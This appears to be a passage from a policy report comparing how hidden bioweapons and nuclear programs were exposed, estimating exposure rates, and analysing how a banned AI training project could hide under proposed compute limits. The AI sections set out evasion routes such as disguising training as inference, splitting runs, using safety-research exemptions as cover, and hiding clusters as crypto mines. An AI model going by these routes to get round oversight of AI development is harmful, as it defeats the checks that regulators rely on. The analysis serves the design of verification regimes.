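| Russia as a whole | Soviet program; closed military institutes; recent renovations | Continuing weapons program, from evidence the US government has not published | Details of current weapons work |
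| Irkutsk | Death after severe pneumonia; isolation of contacts; altered and deleted posts | Early official suspicion of plague | Laboratory infection; a link to weapons |
| Ukraine | American funding of laboratories, some with dangerous microbes | Risk of escape or seizure in wartime | Development of weapons |

### What each kind of error costs

The harm from a false accusation depends mostly on what the accuser does about it. An inspection that finds nothing wastes money and may expose trade secrets. Al-Shifa's destruction deprived a poor country of medicines. Werner Daum, then Germany's ambassador to Sudan, later guessed that several tens of thousands of people had died as a result, but nobody has done a survey that could support that number. The invasion of Iraq had several motives, so not all of the harm it caused can be attributed to the intelligence error. By the end of 2011, Iraq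 Body Count, a group that tallies reported deaths, had recorded more than 100,000 civilians killed by violence.

A false alarm also makes people less willing to believe the next warning. In August 2013 the British government told Parliament, correctly, that Syria's government was very likely responsible for a nerve gas attack near Damascus. Several members cited Iraq as a reason for caution, and the House of Commons voted against military action by 285 to 272. Syria then joined the chemical weapons treaty and agreed to give up its stocks, but in May 2026 its new government announced that it had found chemical weapons that the old one had hidden from inspectors. According to Pandora Report, they included over 20 rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack and more than 50 bombs.

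Accusations against real public health laboratories also harm disease control. They give governments a reason to refuse foreign help, and scientists learn that sharing information about dangerous microbes can make them a target.

Missing a real program can be as serious as raising a false alarm. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, coalition governments had not found Iraq's main germ weapons factory. *Biological Warfare* records that just before the fighting, Saddam personally authorised the use of germ weapons against Israel, Saudi Arabia and American forces if certain conditions arose. The Survey Group thought the likely triggers were a threat to the leadership itself or American use of unconventional weapons. The coalition therefore planned its campaign without knowing which of its actions might provoke a biological attack.

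## How long the programs stayed hidden and why they were found

The six programs stayed hidden for six to twenty years, counting from the start of organised work to the insider's account, physical evidence or admission that established each program's existence. In some cases, organised work began years after the first order or plan. In the table, "first suspicion" means the earliest specific concern that an outside government recorded, even if some details were wrong.

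| Program | Start | First suspicion | Confirmation | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, Biopreparat | 1974 | Late 1970s | October 1989 | 15 years | Insider: Pasechnik's defection |
| Iraq, biological | 1985 | Late 1980s | July 1995 | 10 years | Procurement records and inspections, after a lost war |
| South Africa, Project Coast | 1981 | 1985 or 1986 | Early 1997 | 16 years | Accident: a drugs arrest that led to documents |
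| Libya, Rabta | 1984 | 1985 | June 1990 | 6 years | Suppliers: warnings, then a confession in court |
| Taiwan, nuclear | 1968 | 1966 | January 1988 | 20 years | Insider: Chang's defection |
| Iraq, nuclear | 1982 | 1970s | July 1991 | 9 years | Insider and inspections, after a lost war |

Some of these dates are debatable. Smithson reports that Israeli and American agencies began warning of Iraq's biological program in the late 1980s and identified Salman Pak as a research site in 1989. Libya's date is that of the German supplier's confession, because Libya admitted nothing until 2003. In both nuclear cases, suspicion came before the work began because foreign governments already distrusted the leaders' aims.

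### Evidence the state could not control

In all six cases the decisive evidence was out of the government's reach. Pasechnik, Chang and the Iraqi engineer had left their countries. The records of Iraq's purchases were in European company files, and a West German court heard the confession about Rabta. South Africa's documents were inside the country, but detectives looking for drugs found them first. Satellites helped locate things, especially in Iraq, but pictures alone did not show what a building was for in any of the six cases.

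Insiders were decisive in three cases, so a program's chance of exposure depends partly on how easily its staff can leave and talk. According to Smithson, only a handful of the most trusted Soviet weapons scientists could travel abroad, and those who objected to the work had no free press or independent legislator to approach.

Even when a scientist got out, officials did not always listen. Sergei Popov, who had engineered microbes for the Soviet program, said American intelligence officials did not question him until eight years after he arrived, and then asked little about his own work. One of Alibek's scientific debriefers dismissed his account of engineered microbes as "sheer fantasy". Officials began to accept it only after a veteran of the old American weapons program joined the sessions.

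Defeat in war forced Iraq to admit inspectors with wide powers, and without those inspectors the purchase records would have been much harder to use. In Russia and South Africa, new leaders made it possible to publicly disclose programs that a few foreign officials already knew about or suspected.

### Suspicion, confirmation and response

Outsiders learned about these programs gradually, so a single figure for "years undetected" would be misleading. American analysts had clues about Vozrozhdeniye Island, the Soviet test site, long before anyone defected. A 1965 US intelligence report, described by Smithson, drew on captured German files and on pictures taken in 1957. The analysts declined to call the island a germ weapons site because the test grids looked small, the airstrip was basic and people lived on another island three miles away. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency was still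 calling it a "candidate". The West's discovery of the site could fairly be dated to either the 1960s or the arrival of the defectors.

A correct warning can also rest on weak evidence. Just before the 1991 Gulf War, the CIA reported that Iraq had deployed bombs and artillery rockets filled with germ agents. Iraq had filled bombs, along with missile warheads. But experts who had seen the pre-war intelligence told Smithson that it contained little about specific sites and was "based more on probabilities than evidence". American agencies made a similar inference in 2002 and were wrong, so it would be generous to count the earlier warning as a detection.

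Confirmation may also reach only a few officials. The CIA had been hearing from Chang for several years before he left Taiwan, so Washington probably had confirmation before 1988. After Pasechnik defected in 1989, Britain and the United States kept his account private. Two years later, Meselson and colleagues still described the Sverdlovsk outbreak as an unresolved dispute and suggested that the two governments exchange evidence. The general public had no confirmation of the Soviet program until Yeltsin's statements in 1992, 18 years after it began.

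The response could take longer still. Taiwan shut its reactor within months, while Libya kept the Rabta plant for another 13 years. Smithson argues that after the visits to Soviet and Russian sites, Britain and the United States never applied enough political or economic pressure to force the program to close. Detecting the program earlier would not have made up for that lack of pressure.

Some of the hidden years also came after the main work had stopped. Iraq made no more germ weapons after January 1991, yet its program counts as hidden until 1995. In 1996, before the trunks turned up, South African officials were describing Project Coast as finished. For Iraq, six years is therefore a better measure than ten of how long a working factory can escape notice.

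### A simple estimate

Suppose every hidden program faces the same risk of exposure each year, regardless of its age or size. The best estimate of that yearly rate, λ, is then the number of exposures divided by the total number of years all the programs spent hidden. The chance that a program stays hidden for t years is exp(−λt).

The Soviet and Iraqi biological programs stayed hidden for 15 and 10 years. These two cases alone give two exposures in a combined 25 years, or 0.08 a year. At that rate, the chance of a program staying hidden for five years is exp(−0.4), or about 67 per cent.

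The full table has six exposures in 76 hidden years, or 0.079 per year, which again gives a 67 per cent chance of staying hidden for five years. The match is mostly luck, because the two programs happened to stay hidden for about twelve and a half years on average, nearly the same as all six. Adding the other four cases narrows the standard 95 per cent interval for the five-year chance from between 33 and 95 per cent to between 46 and 87 per cent. That is still very wide, and it assumes that the dates are right and no program is missing.

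The next table shows how much the answer depends on choices about what to count.

| What is counted | Exposures | Hidden years | Rate per year | Hidden after 5 years | Hidden after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet and Iraqi biological programs only | 2 | 25 | 0.080 | 67% | 45% |
| All six programs | 6 | 76 | 0.079 | 67% | 45% |
| All six, from the earliest plausible start | 6 | 94 | 0.064 | 73% | 53% |
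| All six, up to the first formal accusation or confrontation | 6 | 54 | 0.111 | 57% | 33% |
| All six, with the Gulf War as an interruption | 4 | 72 | 0.056 | 76% | 57% |
| All six, plus three imaginary programs hidden for 20 years and never found | 6 | 136 | 0.044 | 80% | 64% |

The earliest plausible start dates are 1971 for the Soviet Union (an edict), 1974 for Iraq (a failed institute) and 1964 for Taiwan (first planning). In the row on accusations, the Soviet count ends in 1984, when Washington began accusing Moscow in its annual reports. Taiwan's ends in 1976, Libya's in 1988 and South Africa's in 1994.

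The Gulf War row adjusts for what statisticians call censoring. Iraq's programs were discovered because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost, and nobody can know how long they would have stayed hidden otherwise. The usual remedy is to count the years they were hidden up to the war but not to count their discovery as an exposure. This seems the fairest treatment for anyone thinking about peacetime, and it raises the five-year chance of staying hidden to about three in four.

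### Where the estimate goes wrong

A constant rate of exposure fits the cases poorly. At 0.079 a year, about two of the six programs should have been exposed within five years, but none was. With a constant rate, the chance of that is about 9 per cent. The risk may instead start low and rise as a program hires more people and buys more equipment. Or efforts caught very early may never grow into anything historians call a program, and so never appear in a table like this. The United States may have stopped one such project in the early 1970s, when it talked West Germany out of selling Taiwan a plutonium plant.

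All six programs were confirmed between 1988 and 1997. They had spent a combined 54 years hidden before 1988 without an exposure, and all six were exposed during the combined 22 hidden years that followed. Choosing the dividing line after seeing the dates exaggerates this contrast. Still, the period included the Gulf War, the Soviet collapse and the end of apartheid, and far fewer programs might have been exposed in a calmer decade. The cases are also not fully independent, since Iraq's defeat opened both of its programs to inspectors.

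The most serious flaw is selection, since the table can include only programs that were found. Baker gives two reasons to think that few secret nuclear weapons programs remain unknown: states usually want others to know that they have the bomb, for deterrence or prestige, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. These reasons are weaker for germ weapons. A member of the BWC gains no prestige by announcing a violation, and poisons meant for quiet murders, like South Africa's, are useful only while they stay secret.

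The last row of the table shows how much this could change the estimate, though the number three is arbitrary. A program that nobody ever finds adds hidden years but no exposure, so leaving such programs out makes concealment look harder than it is. Leaving out efforts that outsiders stopped early has the opposite effect, but probably a smaller one, because each would add only a few hidden years.

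Only more cases would make the estimate much more reliable. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, describes a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70 per cent and then loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky, and only a large set of such forecasts can show which. Similarly, a single program that lasts 20 years, as Taiwan's did, neither confirms nor refutes a rate of 0.08. The estimate is good enough to rule out extreme views, such as that hidden programs nearly always come to light within a couple of years, but not to choose between 60 and 80 per cent.

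### How often intelligence agencies are wrong

Research on nuclear intelligence covers far more than six judgments. Alex Bollfrass, a political scientist writing for Good Authority, compared how well American, British and German agencies tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. By his count, American and British estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, while German estimates were wrong about half the time. When agencies were wrong, they usually underestimated how advanced a country was, and since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

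This suggests that wrongly reporting a program, as agencies did with Iraq in 2003, is less common than missing one. An agency can earn a high overall score by being right year after year about countries where little is happening, and still miss the one that matters. Bollfrass also found that agencies did worse on large and complex programs, especially in countries that produced nuclear energy, where civilian cover is best.

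Other studies found a more mixed record. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments of foreign nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Nearly 80 per cent of those that could be tested were correct, and accuracy rose from very poor in the late 1950s to very good in the 1960s as analysts learned from their mistakes. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on American failures to predict nuclear programs, found both overestimates and underestimates.

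The studies partly measure different things. American forecasters often overestimated how many countries would seek the bomb, because they looked at what each country was capable of. An agency can make that mistake and still underestimate how much progress the countries that do try have made.

Bollfrass found that assessments of programs that imported heavily were typically less accurate, although one would expect foreign trade to leave records. Yet Rabta and Al Hakam were both exposed through their suppliers. Perhaps the records exist but agencies seldom assemble them in time. That was true of Iraq's growth media, which a British company sold in 1988 and UNSCOM did not tally until 1994.

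Nuclear inspections have similarly worked well at the plants they cover and badly elsewhere. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under the standard inspection agreement, though Iraq planned to in 1990. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while the agreement was in force, and inspectors working under it also missed Yugoslav weapons research and South Korean purchases.

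The stronger rules that followed have a cleaner record, but they have rarely been tested and don't settle doubts quickly. For 2021, the IAEA reported that it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted both agreements. These open evaluations show how hard it is to certify that something is absent, but they are not a sign that a state is guilty.

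### AI on both sides

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count four clear clandestine nuclear efforts that came to light between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Their count gives a rate that looks much like the exposure rate above. Four in 34 years is 0.12 a year, or 0.06 without the two that began before 1991.

The similarity is a coincidence. Their figure is the rate at which the whole world discovers programs, while 0.079 is a single hidden program's chance of being discovered in a given year. Converting between them would require knowing how many programs were hidden at the time. They use the count of discovered programs to support an assumption that states begin 0.05 covert weapons attempts a year. That rate will be too low if some attempts never come to light.

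Their main subject is a race between concealment and detection. AI could stand in for some of the specialists a weapons program needs, simulations could replace tests that outsiders might notice, and computer-controlled manufacturing could replace foreign purchases. To detect programs, software can scan satellite pictures, search trade and shipping records for odd patterns, and combine readings from many sensors. They expect concealment to improve steadily, because companies build the underlying tools for ordinary customers. Detection has tended to improve in jumps after a failure, as nuclear inspection did after Iraq.

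Their model gives each side a score, starting at 20 for concealment and 50 for detection, and converts the difference into a chance of detection of at least 10 per cent. It then adds up the covert attempts that would go undetected over ten years.

| Speed of AI progress | Detection improves as in the past | Large early investment in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.13 |
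| Very fast | 0.40 | 0.39 |

At 0.05 attempts a year, the model gives half an attempt per decade. About a third of attempts go undetected in the slow case and four fifths in the very fast one. In another version of the model, weak detection leads more states to try. The number of undetected attempts in the very fast case then rises to 1.44, and heavy investment in detection lowers it only to 0.90.

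Allison and Herzog are right to offer their model as a way to structure thinking rather than as a forecast, because the scores are invented and the results follow from them. The slow case, in which AI levels off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, is already out of date. Their account of the mechanism is more useful than the numbers. Insiders or suppliers exposed five of the six programs in the comparison table, and a program that needs fewer specialists and fewer imports has fewer insiders and suppliers who could expose it. Covert AI research may be harder to find than past weapons programs, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), because only its chips and data centres leave much of a physical footprint.

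### Would routine inspections have found them sooner?

No routine inspection exposed any of the six programs, but only the two nuclear ones were open to routine inspection. Those two stayed hidden for 20 and 9 years, so they were found no sooner than the rest. Inspectors were watching the declared fuel, and Iraq built its enrichment program elsewhere, which probably made the program slower and more expensive, an effect that the number of years hidden doesn't measure.

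People who think inspections of biology would work can point to Al Hakam, where the cover story failed within months once UNSCOM checked it against Iraq's purchases. They can also cite senior scientists from the American drug industry who worked with Amy Smithson. She described that work in *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (2011), an online debate run by the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), a network of civil society groups. The scientists rated 14 aspects of a commercial site by how well an inspection would reveal a mismatch with the site's stated purpose. They rated seven high or very high, including supplies and the processing that follows fermentation, and three medium to high, including animal facilities. The other four scored lower, including waste treatment if inspectors could not take samples.

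These scientists were used to American drug regulators, who can arrive without notice, look into any record and stay as long as they like. They gave the inspection rules in the draft BWC protocol of 2001 a "D" because the teams were too small and the tours too short. Much of the disagreement over whether inspections work is therefore about which kind of inspection is meant. Still, the ratings are expert opinion. The group designed trial inspections to test its method, but the US government had not resumed such trials by 2011.

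The United States and Britain had drawn different conclusions from earlier trial inspections. The United States ran two, in 1995 and 1996, and concluded that companies would lose confidential information. Britain ran its own and concluded that rules limiting what inspectors see could deal with the problem. Neither conclusion addresses whether inspectors would catch a skilled violator.

Supporters add that unreliable inspections can still be worthwhile. In the BWPP debate, VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification, argued that regular checks may deter a state even if the chance of detection is below 5 per cent.

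By the simple estimate, inspections that added even a 0.05 yearly risk of discovery to the 0.079 in the table would cut the average hidden time from almost 13 years to just under eight. This assumes that the risk stays the same when the state knows inspectors are coming, but both the Soviet Union and Iraq cleaned their sites before the first visit.

The strongest objection is that the states that mattered would have refused inspection. Leitenberg notes that the Soviet Union would not consider on-site verification before the Stockholm conference of 1986, so inspection would have been impossible for twelve of Biopreparat's fifteen hidden years. Inspectors admitted after 1986 would have met a well-prepared cover. Meselson and colleagues note that the Soviet declaration described none of the centres with the highest containment as military. The visitors of 1991 did see incriminating equipment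 at Biopreparat institutes, but they already had Pasechnik's account of the work there.

The number of places to inspect is another difficulty. An article from the Indian defence research institute IDSA (2023) reports that some 17,000 institutions published work in biology in 2022. At a thousand visits a year, inspectors would need 17 years to visit each one once. A sensible system would concentrate on the riskier sites, as the 2001 draft did, but that would give violators a good reason to use the others. The article also reports doubts about whether material accounting can work in biology, but says some form of routine inspection may be technically possible.

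Routine inspections under the BWC could have reached only two of the six programs, the Soviet and South African ones. Iraq had not ratified the treaty, Rabta was a chemical plant, and the remaining two programs were nuclear. In South Africa, an experienced team might have asked why a contract laboratory studied untraceable poisons, but only if it saw the right records.

Routine visits to declared sites alone would therefore probably have exposed few of these programs sooner. The case for such visits is stronger when what inspectors are told can be checked against other evidence. Bollfrass found that stricter nuclear inspections tended to go with more accurate intelligence, even where inspectors were only checking the accounts of declared installations. This may simply be because countries that accept strict inspections are easier for intelligence agencies to assess. But inspectors' questions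 also make a government commit to an explanation. UNSCOM could compare Iraq's imports of growth media with hospital demand only because Iraq had said the media were for hospitals.

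## Where a banned AI project could hide under tool-only rules

No tool-only regime for AI is in force, but several groups have drafted rules in enough detail to show where a banned project might hide. The drafts measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. They give totals as powers of ten, so 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times as much computing as 10²⁴.

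### What the drafts would ban and permit

The physicist Anthony Aguirre describes permitted tools most fully, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay he revised in 2025. He sees the most danger in systems that combine autonomy, generality and very high capability. He considers an AI with only one of these properties a fairly safe tool, such as a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, or the superhuman Go program AlphaGo. Systems with two need careful management, but he would allow some powerful ones, including a general "oracle" that answers questions and takes no action. He would hold developers of systems with all three strictly liable for any harm. A hard cap on computing would keep anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

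*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, is more centralised. Aguirre, who also endorses it, says it would put all work on the most advanced AI through a single international body and use categorical bans instead of graduated rules.

The strictest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban large training runs and research into making AI more capable. People could keep using existing models, even ones above the new limit. Developers could train small models freely and medium-sized ones under supervision, and the coalition could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

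The MIRI draft also avoids a weakness of the BWC, under which a violation depends on what the work is for. It treats any unauthorised development above its limits as aimed at superintelligence, so an oversized training run would be a breach whatever purpose its owner claimed.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the numbers in these drafts. The H100 in the last row is an Nvidia AI chip.

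| | *Keep the Future Human* | Miotti and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Ban on further training of an existing model above | No separate limit | No number; a licence for changes that add capability | 10²³ FLOP |
| Oversight of training from | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Ban on computing speed above | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | None |
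| Oversight of computing speed from | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 16 H100s, or about 1.6×10¹⁶ FLOP per second |

The strict limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues set theirs slightly below the training compute of some models already in use in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3×10²⁴ FLOP. They reasoned that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and that better methods will get more out of the same compute. Aguirre's limit was higher than the training compute of any model that existed when he wrote. A fourth proposal, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would therefore be legal under two of the four proposals and illegal under the others.

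Proposals from 2026 rely less on a fixed definition of a tool. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Under its plan, all AI research would be public and dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls this openness central to the plan, because each side could see the other's research and ask for a ban on whatever alarmed it. Governments would not have to define a tool in advance, but they would have to be confident that nobody was doing research in secret.

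None of this is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues themselves write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

### Forbidden training in a declared data centre

AI chips are used mainly for training, which adjusts the numbers inside a model (its weights), and inference, which runs the finished model for users. The same chips can do both, much as one fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a pathogen. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, observes that cheating on almost any limit on AI development means doing the prohibited work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. Those chips could be in a building that inspectors visit every week.

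A cheat could disguise training as inference. Reinforcement learning has made this easier. In this later stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and the software reinforces the behavior that worked. Much of this stage is running the model, so from outside it can look like serving customers.

A developer could also split one large training run into several small ones. The accounting rules in *Keep the Future Human* would catch some of this. Extra training counts towards the original model's compute total, and a "distilled" model, which learns from a larger model's output, inherits the larger model's total. But the rules do not count trial models that a developer discards on human judgement, which may leave out much of the experimentation. They also depend on developers honestly reporting which models a model was built from, because its weights do not reliably reveal this.

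The exceptions offer better cover. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition's technical staff may authorise activities such as safety evaluations and let them exceed the strict limit under supervision. Safety research resembles the protective research that the BWC permits. To study whether an AI can deceive its monitors or improve its own code, a laboratory needs a model that can do these things and staff who know how to get it to do them. The laboratory also has a respectable reason for secrecy, which a government could use to hide a banned project, as Soviet officials did with the claim of defensive work.

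Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring developers to report every run above 10²² FLOP before it starts and submit the training code and data for review. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each run, which could use only methods on an approved list. Nuclear inspectors at Tuwaitha had far less access. But Iraq had not declared most of its forbidden work there, and a reporting rule likewise does not reveal runs that developers fail to report.

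### How fast a permitted centre could switch

A data centre that lawfully serves a small model already has most of what a banned training run needs. The Soviet standby plants needed special military sections, but converting a data centre may require only a change of software. Large training runs need very fast connections between chips, so finding these in a centre that supposedly serves only small models would be a physical clue to a banned run, like the expensive air filters at Al Hakam. They would be weaker evidence in a centre that serves large models, which also use such connections for inference.

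The length of the switch depends on the number of chips. Nvidia rates an H100 at about 9.9×10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the number format usual for training. In practice a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that, or about 4×10¹⁴. The time t in seconds for N chips to complete C FLOP is then

t = C / (N × 4×10¹⁴).

Ten thousand H100s together do 4×10¹⁸ useful FLOP per second, so they reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. The table gives the times for clusters of other sizes. Newer chips are faster, so the first column gives each cluster's size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing capacity.

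| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

These times are for one successful run by people who already have working code and data. Failed attempts and experiments would lengthen them. Less precise arithmetic could shorten them, perhaps by half.

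Three days is very little warning. Al Hakam's biopesticide line supposedly needed a week, more than twice as long. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, but quick access helps only if someone raises the alarm at once.

A higher limit takes longer to break, but the extra time is no help if dangerous models need less computing than the limit allows. Suppose a government with 10,000 H100s secretly wants to train a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the MIRI limit, it would be in breach on the third day, and inspectors would have more than nine months left to catch it before training finished. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, it would never breach the training cap, and if it had registered the run, inspectors who arrived halfway through would find nothing wrong.

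Limits on computing speed make a switch slower. A cluster at Miotti and colleagues' ceiling of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, even running constantly at full speed. But it could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under four months.

The fastest way to switch to banned work is to train an existing model further. Ten thousand H100s would take a lawfully held model past the MIRI draft's separate limit of 10²³ operations for such training in about seven hours.

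### Clusters that nobody has declared

An undeclared cluster has to either escape notice or pass for something else. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, using public sources. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for many hidden clusters or, in theory, one enormous one.

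Size largely determines whether outsiders can find a cluster. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, twice the power supply of the American bacterial weapons plant X-201, and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. The cooling machines for a cluster of 1,000 look like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly find clusters of 10,000 or more if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller ones are much harder to find. If the owner is trying to hide the cluster, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000. The first conclusion rests on one study of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

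A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would break the MIRI limit in about a month, but would need 80 years to reach 10²⁷ operations. A low limit is much harder to enforce against hidden clusters because more of them are big enough to break it. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the computing needed for dangerous AI falls, regulators will have to lower the limit, and the search for hidden clusters will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

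The MIRI draft also lets anyone keep a cluster of up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without declaring it. At the speed assumed in the table, 16 chips would pass the 10²² FLOP reporting threshold in 18 days and the limit on further training in about six months. Scher and colleagues note that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless, though better methods could change that. Someone could also link many small clusters over the internet. This would be illegal because the draft counts chips that work together as one cluster, but the rule doesn't make such links easier to detect.

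An undeclared cluster could also be disguised as a civilian facility. A cryptocurrency mine is one possible cover, since mines also fill buildings with computers and draw heavy, steady power. American officials have identified 137 mines in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts.

The weapons programs stayed hidden for years, but an AI project might need to hide for only a few months. The six past cases were exposed at an average rate of 0.079 a year. At that rate, a project that had to stay secret for 290 days would have about a 6 per cent chance of being discovered. Building the cluster would take more time and increase the risk, and nobody knows whether the old rate would apply to AI.

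### Whether computing marks the line

All these calculations assume that the amount of computing used to train a model is some indication of how dangerous it is. Figures that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2026 weaken that assumption. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took considerably less.

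Two of the drafts would permit such models with a licence or registration, and the models fall below those drafts' limits by at least a factor of ten. Yet these are general systems that companies use as autonomous agents, which makes them very different from a passive oracle. The MIRI limit would probably ban them, since it requires a model to use less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute would miss some capable models. He cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, that had escaped regulation for this reason. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has supported a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ since June. That threshold would determine which developers are regulated, but it would not ban anything. Anthropic expects it to bring more of its own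 models under the rules, which makes the recommendation more credible than if it mainly burdened competitors.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing, because small unmonitored clusters may soon be dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the figures describe only "most" Claude models, so the strongest could have used more computing, and worked through an example in which one took 3×10²⁶. That number is a guess, but it is still below a cap of 10²⁷.

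The total also depends on the counting rules. Anthropic's figures include later stages of training, according to backslashN, but they may not include larger models whose output helped train smaller ones. Aguirre's rules would count those larger models, so his total for the same model could be higher.

As training methods improve, any fixed computing limit becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that pace, an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now would need only 10²⁴ in a little over four years. If the requirement fell ninefold each year, the same drop would take about two years.

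METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent staff to work at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR measured test scores, not computing needs, so its result does not mean that the yearly fall in those needs has gone from threefold to ninefold. It does suggest that a limit based on the old trend would become outdated sooner than expected.

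A model's abilities also depend on the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a different dividing line, proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But three Claude models with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 149 while GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss, scored 137. Radar Digital notes that the test settings varied, so small gaps mean little. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

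Computing is an even poorer measure of whether something is a tool. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4, according to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. A cap on computing would leave such narrow tools alone, as Aguirre intends, but computing does not measure autonomy. He accepts that it is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk.

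Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They use a limit on training compute because chips and hours can be counted in advance. A low limit can therefore give early warning that somebody is building something large, and their ban on research is meant to slow the fall in computing needs. But a limit of 10²⁷ no longer separates tools from the systems that the drafts aim to prevent, and may never have done so.

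### What differs from biology

Chips are much easier to track than microbes, which can be regrown from a single vial. A cheat has to buy chips from a few suppliers who keep records, as Iraq did with the growth media that exposed its biological weapons program. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors. Three firms make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for advanced AI chips is infeasible today. Chips also survive use, which lets inspectors recount them later but also keeps a hidden stock useful.

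Once training is finished, this advantage mostly disappears. A model is a file, and a copy works as well as the original. One hidden copy is enough to start again, as with the seed stocks that UNMOVIC could never account for. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the MIRI limit and released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using these. They also warn that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which requires more intrusive checks.

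A permitted tool can also become more autonomous after training. Its owner can train it further, or add software that gives it a goal, access to a computer and permission to keep working. The MIRI draft's list of restricted methods leaves out techniques that do not change the weights, such as prompting, so adding this software might not count as training under the draft. Aguirre would give passive systems lighter liability, but only if they have very little ability to act without people "even under modest modification". This condition is sensible, but it is hard to prove that a system meets it, and Aguirre admits that a very capable general system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one.

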